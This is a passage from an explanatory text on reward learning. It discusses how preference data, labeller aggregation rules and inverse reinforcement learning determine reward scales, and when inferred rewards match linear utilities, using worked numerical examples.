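Asking people how much they prefer one response to another takes extra work, so Kaufmann and colleagues look for signs of preference strength in data that engineers may already have. For example, people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. But the time they take also depends on how fast they generally are and how long the responses are.

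ResponseRank compares decision times only within groups where they should mean roughly the same thing, such as choices by one labeller. It sorts the choices in each group from fastest to slowest, then fits scores so that the chosen response scores higher in every pair, by a larger margin when the choice was faster. Only the order of the times matters, so one very slow choice can't distort the scale. If a group contains a single choice, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

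In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry with 61–83% of the data. Response times didn't help on MultiPref, a real dataset, possibly because the labellers also had to answer other questions about each pair. Agreement among the four labellers who judged each pair raised scores on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. Labellers' statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised them by 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

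Agreement among labellers is a doubtful measure of how much a choice matters. All four labellers would probably agree about an obvious spelling mistake but might split over two pieces of medical advice. RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model puts the right response first, so a higher score doesn't show that the gaps between rewards are right. The improvement may come from cleaner information about which choices to trust.

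Even a perfect measure of preference strength would yield Shapley's scale, which is based on comparing improvements. That scale gives correct values for gambles only under the additional axiom connecting the two scales, and Nina violates that axiom.

### Choices that no scores fit

Suppose labellers as a group choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time. To match these rates, the response chosen more often in each pair must score ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. But if a scores 0.69 higher than b, and b scores 0.69 higher than c, then a scores 1.39 higher than c, whereas the third rate requires c to score higher than a. By symmetry, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

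Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that describing the responses in more detail can make one part of the problem worse. A reward model scores a response from a list of features. If the features don't distinguish a from c, those two responses must get the same score, although people offered both choose c two thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three responses, they capture the whole cycle, but the model still can't fit it.

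The avoidable part of the penalty is provably the sum of two terms, the information lost by treating different responses as the same and the added penalty from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale. When each new feature only adds distinctions, a lower bound on the first term never rises and a lower bound on the second never falls. In tests on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot conversations, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Training the features and the scores together doesn't guarantee reaching this point.

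The penalty measures how well scores predict choices, not how close they are to utilities. Suppose three labellers rank responses a, b and c in the orders abc, bca and cab, and each assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to first, second and third place. Their choices produce the cycle above, and each response has an average utility of 1. The equal scores are therefore exactly right as average utilities, even if they predict individual choices badly.

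If the first labeller's utilities were 20, 10 and 0 instead, the averages would be 7 for a, 4 for b and 1 for c. Labellers who choose without error would make the same choices, so the fitted scores would still be equal.

### Adding up different people

Harsanyi's theorem is the usual argument for averaging people's utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, state it for reward learning. Suppose each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, and so do society's. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is, and that it treats everyone symmetrically. Then society must rank lotteries by the sum of people's utilities. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that the utilities they use are for definite outcomes, not lotteries, so the theorem doesn't directly justify adding fitted scores.

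Even when utilities are derived from preferences over gambles, each person's unit is arbitrary, as it was for Maria and Tom, so symmetry has no clear meaning until we choose a unit for everyone.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this on the grounds that a reward can be multiplied by a constant, but that applies only within a single ranking. Dividing different people's amounts by different constants means deciding that a typical improvement matters equally to each of them. This may be fairer than letting the labeller who names the largest sums dominate, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

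The Bradley–Terry model sets the units of utility differently, relative to the noise in people's choices. If everyone's choices are equally noisy, as Aouad and colleagues assume, the model assigns larger utilities to people who choose more consistently. A careful labeller with mild opinions can therefore count for more than a tired one with strong opinions.

Fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices doesn't recover the average utility, even if we accept these units. In a version of Aouad and colleagues' example, 70% of users give a response a utility of 1 and the other 30% give it −10. Everyone gives the alternative 0. The response's average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. But the first group chooses it 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so users choose it about 51% of the time overall. Its fitted score is therefore about +0.05, and training would favour it. Changing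 −10 to −1,000 would make almost no difference, because the second group already rejects the response almost every time.

Aouad and colleagues derive a formula for how this happens when utilities are weighted sums of features and the differences between the features of paired responses are normally distributed. The pooled fit recovers an average in which each person is weighted by the average variance of their choices, so people who choose more consistently get less weight. This weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of the preferences it multiplies, so a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that the fit ignores people with extremely strong preferences. In the example, the 30% still lower the response's share of choices from 73% to 51%, but even stronger preferences wouldn't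 lower it further.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with enough data and no limits on the scores, the pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Here, a response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to another candidate response chosen at random.

This ranking depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the responses abc and 40% rank them bca. If labellers compare only a and b, then a wins with 60%. Adding c gives the following results:

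| Response | Wins against a | Wins against b | Wins against c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| b | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| c | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Now b gets the highest score, although nobody's preference between a and b has changed. In Herstein and Milnor's theory, a person's preference between a and b determines which has the higher utility, and adding other alternatives doesn't change that. Halpern and colleagues report that adding near-copies of a response can also change the scores. This matters for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

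### What the Sign Estimator recovers

Aouad and colleagues propose the Sign Estimator, which fits the scores so that the chosen response ranks first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of its lead, rather than matching the choice frequencies. With enough data, the fitted scores agree with the majority on every pair if any set of scores can.

The Sign Estimator provably ranks responses in the same order as their average utilities if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. Then for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount, and the majority favours the response with the higher average. The 70/30 example isn't symmetric, and the Sign Estimator also fails there because 51% still choose the response with the lower average utility.

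Under stronger assumptions, the order yields a cardinal scale too. Suppose average utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as accuracy and brevity. One comparison might show that a certain gain in accuracy outweighs a certain loss of brevity, and another that a smaller gain does not. Enough comparisons determine the ratio of the weights, and therefore all ratios of utility differences. Linearity in the features fixes the scale here, as linearity in the probabilities does for Herstein and Milnor. We must still assume separately that the resulting numbers give the right values for gambles.

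Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of real individuals and asked how likely each was to prefer one response to another, for 43,834 pairs. They then calculated utilities for each simulated person and compared the average with the estimates:

| | Standard pooled fit | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
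| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

The improvement is substantial, and it appeared even though these utilities weren't symmetric. But an angle of 41° is still far from a match. The "true" utilities also came from choice probabilities through the same logistic formula, so the test measures how well each method averages utilities of that kind, but not whether they are the right utilities to average.

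No method can always find the response with the highest average utility from pooled frequencies. Halpern and colleagues explain that a method could do so only if the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with its lead in utility. With the logistic curve, the 70/30 population produces the same 51% as a population in which everyone gives the response a utility of +0.05, even though the response's average utility in the 70/30 population is negative.

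They also report bounds on the loss when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and a number η measures how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. In the worst case, the best response has a higher average utility than the response that the pooled fit scores highest, by a factor that grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per person, no method can keep the worst-case factor below about η/2 when η is large. Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit by dropping the scores and looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Asking each person for two comparisons can help more, because under some conditions it reveals how preferences vary across the population.

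### What training does with the gaps

Training maximizes a language model's expected score, so the gaps between scores affect the result in at least three ways. If the model could give its best response to every prompt with certainty, the order of the scores would be enough.

First, a language model can't always produce the response it aims for. Suppose it can either give a safe answer, b, or attempt a difficult one that turns out excellent (a) half the time and wrong (c) otherwise. It is then choosing between b and an even gamble on a and c. Training with scores of 3, 2 and 0 for a, b and c favours the safe answer, while scores of 3, 1 and 0 favour the attempt.

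Second, improving the responses to some prompts can make others worse, because the same parameters produce all of them. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 test examples through a DPO run. The average penalty fell, but for 27% of the examples the penalty was higher at the end than at the start. Training therefore trades improvements against each other even if no one has decided how much each is worth.

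Third, engineers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. When nothing else limits training, the solution given by Halpern and colleagues makes each response's new probability proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. If responses a, b and c start out equally likely and β = 1, b ends up with a probability of 26% when the scores are 3, 2 and 0, but 11% when they are 3, 1 and 0. Aouad and colleagues confirm that two rewards with the same order can lead to different policies under this penalty, and that order is enough when there is no penalty and the outputs are deterministic.

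Engineers can reply that a reward model is only a training tool, so its scores needn't be anyone's utilities. Halpern and colleagues agree that the model matters only through the policy it produces. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes a related point about random rewards. Most uses need only their average, so it does no harm if the data don't determine the rest of the distribution. Similarly, an error in the gaps between scores does no harm if it doesn't change which policy is best. Engineers can also test the finished language model and adjust β or collect more data if they don't like the result.

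This is a good defence of reward models that work, but someone still has to judge whether the behaviour is good. A language model gives different responses with different probabilities, so judging its behaviour means ranking lotteries over responses. If that ranking satisfies the axioms, it has a linear utility. Training on the scores can then lead away from the best policy if the differences between scores depart too much from the differences in that utility.

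The usual tests may not detect the difference. Whitfill and Slocum report that their method raised the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 from 3.8% to 5.9% on the Arena-Hard benchmark. But a win rate gives equal weight to a corrected spelling mistake and a corrected medical error, and they object to ordinary training data for the same reason. Asking people to compare whole language models would avoid this problem, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two of them.

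## Rewards inferred from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning means finding a reward under which an agent's observed behaviour over time would be optimal. Unlike fitting a reward model, it does not require people to answer questions, so it can be applied to a mouse, or to a good driver who may be unable to explain what makes driving good. Economists and control engineers had studied related problems for decades before Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

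A reward inferred from behaviour may carry over to situations nobody has observed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with copying a driver's actions, which might teach a car to turn right at one intersection. But many rewards can make the same policy optimal. Economists call the problem of telling such explanations apart "identification", and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as the defining challenge of econometrics.

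### What one policy leaves open

If the reward is 0 at every step, all policies have the same return, so all of them are optimal, including the one we observed. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out this reward, because an agent with it could behave in any way. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore require a method to find the right reward only when the true reward isn't constant.

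A constant utility causes less trouble in Herstein and Milnor's theory than when rewards are inferred from behaviour. It represents only people who are indifferent between all alternatives, and the theorem takes a person's indifferences as given. An observer sees only what the agent chose, and the agent may have liked another option just as much.

Excluding constant rewards still leaves much about the reward undetermined. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps square y has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. If the agent's paths fit both explanations, we can't tell whether y has a reward.

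We can also change the rewards in a way that never affects which policies are optimal. Let Φ give each state a number, called its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the task. For every step from a state s to a state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. This is potential shaping. If a history visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted additions are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

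The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps, the total is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term is 0 if the task ends at sₙ, and it shrinks towards 0 if the task never ends and γ is below 1. Either way, the return changes by −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the same policies remain optimal.

For example, the cleaning robot's rewards on its three-step trip were −1, −1 and 10, for a return of 6.2 with γ = 0.9. Suppose its starting point and the two places on the way have potentials of 2, 4 and 6. The rewards become 0.6, 0.4 and 4, for a return of 4.2. If the robot wastes a step at the start, its return is 4.58 with the old rewards and 2.58 with the new ones. The change lowers both returns by 2, although the new rewards make it look as if the robot likes being away from its charger.

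In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) present shaping as an addition to the positive linear transformation of utility theory. They prove that any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy optimal, unless we know more about the environment.

### Comparison with the freedom of a utility

A linear utility is fixed except for two numbers, its zero and its unit. Shaping a reward allows a free choice of one number, Φ(s), for every state s, but if every history starts in s₀, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from all their returns. It therefore changes only the zero of the utilities of whole histories.

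Joar Skalse and colleagues work out this relationship in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They ask what would remain unknown about a reward if we had unlimited data of a given kind from one environment. The table gives some of their results, leaving aside rewards for steps that can't occur:

| Data | What remains free |
|---|---|
| All the optimal policies | The value of each state, and how much worse each non-optimal action is |
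| The return of every history from its start | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every starting state |
| Choices between lotteries over those histories | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the unit |
| Error-free rankings of partial histories | At least the unit, and in some environments any increasing change that keeps 0 at 0 |
| Comparisons of partial histories with Bradley–Terry errors of known size | Nothing |

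The row on lotteries restates, in terms of rewards, the fact that a linear utility is unique up to positive affine changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward changes allowed in that row are exactly those that change the return by a positive affine transformation. Shaping must give all starting states the same potential, because otherwise it would change comparisons between histories that start in different states.

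Partial histories reveal more because they can stop in any state, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't disappear. For the same reason, only the unit of Bowling and colleagues' reward was free. The last row shows how much the assumed errors contribute, since the same comparisons without errors leave more of the reward undetermined. The result may not hold with a different pattern of errors.

An optimal policy tells us much less than choices between lotteries do, because it never compares two bad actions.

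### When the environment changes

These ambiguities are mostly harmless if we only want to repeat the behaviour in the same environment, because any reward with the same optimal policies will do. Even then, error-free rankings of partial histories can be insufficient, because order alone doesn't determine the value of a gamble. The ambiguities become a problem when we use the reward in a different environment.

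Suppose one lever opens room A and another opens room B. An agent that gets 10 in room A and 5 in room B pulls the first lever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that gets 9 for pulling the first lever, 4.5 for pulling the second and nothing in either room also pulls the first. We can't tell from their choices between the levers which reward each agent has. But if someone swaps which room each lever opens, the first agent switches levers and the second doesn't.

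The two rewards differ by shaping, with potentials of 10 for room A and 5 for room B. This shaping would have been harmless in any environment if we had attached the extra reward to entering a room, but we attached it to pulling a lever, which is equivalent only as long as each lever keeps opening the same room.

Rewards that depend on the next state have another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for the first and 0 for the second average 5, and so do rewards of 0 and 10. If the first state becomes 90% likely, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that for many kinds of data, including the agent's policy, the inferred average reward can be any number for actions whose effects have changed. A reward that depends only on the state and action avoids this ambiguity, but not the one in the lever example.

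### Varied environments as gambles

We can also reduce the ambiguity by changing the environment. Suppose a mouse is in a chamber with food b. It can stay, or take a passage that leads to food a with probability p and to food d otherwise, and it remains wherever it ends up. The experimenter varies p. If the mouse stays when p is below 0.7 and leaves when p is above 0.7, it finds b exactly as good as a 70% chance of a and a 30% chance of d. On the scale u(a) = 1 and u(d) = 0, u(b) is therefore 0.7.

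This is the standard gamble used to measure the utility of Maria's week in Greece, with a passage instead of a question. Amin and Singh use it to measure the reward of every state. They first find the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble on the best and worst states. Because every option lasts forever, discounting scales all the returns equally, so the observer doesn't need to know γ.

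Each new environment tests all the states at once. With 100 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to narrow every other reward to less than 1% of the range between the best and worst rewards. This determines the rewards up to a positive affine transformation. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the agent acts forever with a fixed discount.

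Few experimenters can control an environment so completely. Someone who can only move the walls of a maze can vary distances instead of probabilities. Suppose the agent on the grid prefers going to y, four steps away, to going to x, eleven steps away, and no other square has a reward. Then the reward at y must be more than γ⁷ times the reward at x, which is about 21% of it if γ = 0.8. We need to know the discount to make this comparison, but not to make the one with the gamble.

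Amin and Singh simulated such mazes on a grid of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had 1 and the rest had 0. With only one maze, even the best version of a standard method had a largest error on any square that averaged more than 5. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible was effective.

A known reward can also replace the gamble. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who brings the same private reward to every task, such as a concern for pedestrians when driving. The engineer adds a known reward for the task, such as one for parking successfully. The engineer can then measure the private reward by varying the known one until the person switches between staying in a state and leaving it. This resembles asking labellers how much they would pay for a better response. The method gives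 the private reward a definite unit, but only if the person adds the two rewards together.

If the engineer can't choose the tasks, the tasks may all be alike and reveal little. Amin and colleagues therefore aim only to limit how often a learning agent does noticeably worse than the person would. Their algorithm learns from a demonstration after each such mistake, and the upper limit on the number of mistakes grows slightly faster than the square of the number of states.

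### The agent's beliefs and competence

The mouse's switch at 0.7 gives the right utility only if the mouse knows the probability, which it has to learn from experience. If it found food a on four of its first five trips and acts as if the chance were 0.8, then the switch means that u(b) = 0.8. If it keeps choosing b out of habit, or because it dislikes the passage, we will overestimate how much it likes b.

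We also assume that the foods are worth the same to it in every version of the maze. One switch point doesn't show that its preferences satisfy independence. We would have to measure b with other foods as anchors and check that the measurements agree, as with Petra.

Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. People rarely do, and an observer with the wrong model of their mistakes may infer the wrong reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which an inference is robust to errors in that model. It concludes that we can never realistically eliminate ambiguity or wrong assumptions, "except possibly in very narrow domains".

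### Agents that choose at random

Researchers often assume that agents are Boltzmann-rational. The probability of taking action a in state s is then proportional to

e^(βQ(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking that action and continuing well, and β measures how strongly value affects choice. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to expected returns.

Under this assumption, the zero reward predicts that the agent takes all actions equally often, so it no longer fits an agent with a favourite action. The frequencies also show how much better one action is than another, but they still don't separate the reward for an action from the value of what follows. The two agents in the lever example choose the first lever at the same rate, because its advantage is 4.5 in both cases.

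Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many unknowns remain in the rewards once the policy is observed. An agent with ten states and four actions has 40 rewards, one for each action in each state. The four action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only 30 independent numbers. That leaves ten unknowns, which we can take to be the values of the ten states. For any choice of these values, exactly one set of rewards produces both the values and the observed policy.

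A second agent with the same reward supplies 30 more numbers if it has a different discount or its actions have different effects. Cao and colleagues prove that when the two settings differ enough, the agents' behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result.

A deadline can have the same effect as a second environment. On the last step, an agent can't benefit from the room it is about to enter, so its choice shows whether it likes the lever itself. Cao and colleagues prove that changes in behaviour as a deadline approaches can determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward function stays the same over time and we know the reward for the final state.

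The method fails in some environments. Suppose a robot on a chessboard must move to a neighbouring square at every step, so that it always alternates between black and white. Adding c to the reward for every black square and subtracting c/γ from the reward for every white one changes the value of all its options by the same amount, so its choices stay the same.

### Mistakes or a taste for randomness

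An agent can fit the Boltzmann formula because it wants the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, or because it maximizes its return plus an entropy bonus and so wants to randomize. Only the second conflicts with independence, because a preference for randomizing makes a random choice worth more than the average of the actions it mixes, as it did for the robot at the pillar. Mistakes are failures to act on a preference, so they are compatible with independence.

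An observer who confuses the two will infer the wrong rewards. Suppose one corridor leads to a room with one door, and a second corridor leads to a room with two doors. Every door has a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. An agent that only makes mistakes chooses the corridors equally often. With β = 1, an agent with the bonus values the second room at 1.69 (1 for the door and 0.69 for the choice) and takes the second corridor two thirds of the time. An observer who thinks these choices are mistakes will conclude that the second corridor has an extra reward of 0.69.

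As described earlier, Pitis's *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* removes the conflict by applying independence only to chance in the environment and using separate axioms for the agent's own choices.

One axiom for choices requires the odds of choosing one action over another to depend only on the difference between their values. As in Luce's theory, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, while the corresponding differences in value add. If better actions are also more likely to be chosen, the odds must therefore grow exponentially with the difference in value. The argument needs at least three actions because the multiplication rule involves a third action.

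Under another axiom, the probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed. Pitis proves that an action with probability q must then contribute −ln(1 − q)/β to the value of the menu. If the menu has two equally good actions, removing one lowers the menu's value by (ln 2)/β, or about 0.69/β, which equals the entropy bonus for choosing between them.

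Pitis acknowledges that this is a strong assumption and that the axioms don't explain why choice is valuable. An agent that values a random choice among actions at the average of their values violates the axiom, because losing one of several equally good actions doesn't make the agent worse off.

### Testing the inferred reward with gambles

If an agent satisfies Pitis's axioms, its reward represents a linear utility over fixed plans. But an observer infers that reward from the agent's choices, so the value of having a choice can distort the inferred reward.

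Suppose the mouse gets 10 per step from food a, 7 from b and nothing from d, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. It also gets an entropy bonus, so we look for the probability p at which it takes the passage half the time. If the other two chambers offer no further choices, this happens at about p = 0.76. Staying with b lets the mouse choose again at the next step, and the entropy bonus for that choice adds 0.9 × 0.69, or about 0.62, per step. The observer would conclude that u(b) = 0.76, although the value calculated from the food rewards alone is 0.7.

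In Amin and Singh's design, the agent has two actions in every state, even where both have the same effect. The mouse then gets the same bonus wherever it goes, so the bonuses cancel and it takes the passage half the time at p = 0.7. Pitis's repair therefore lets us recover the utility from this experiment, as long as the options offer equal opportunities to choose.

This solution depends on counting two levers with the same effect as a real choice. Pitis describes a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. The Boltzmann formula gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability, and Pitis recommends grouping similar actions in such cases. An observer therefore has to know which actions the agent treats as different. If the mouse ignores the duplicates, they add nothing to its value and the distortion returns.

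Pitis also proposes the axioms as rules for designing agents, so we can't assume that a mouse or a driver follows them. The unknown β is less of a problem, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. The unit of the reward is therefore arbitrary, as it is for any utility.

Gambles can test whether the axioms fit a particular agent. Suppose every chamber offers the same opportunities to choose, and that when p is 0 or 1 the mouse's choices imply total values of 3 for a, 2.1 for b and 0 for d. The value of b is 0.7 of the way from that of d to that of a, so the mouse should take the passage half the time at p = 0.7. If it takes the passage half the time at p = 0.5 instead, the fitted reward may still predict its choices between foods it is sure to get, but it isn't a linear utility for the mouse's gambles.
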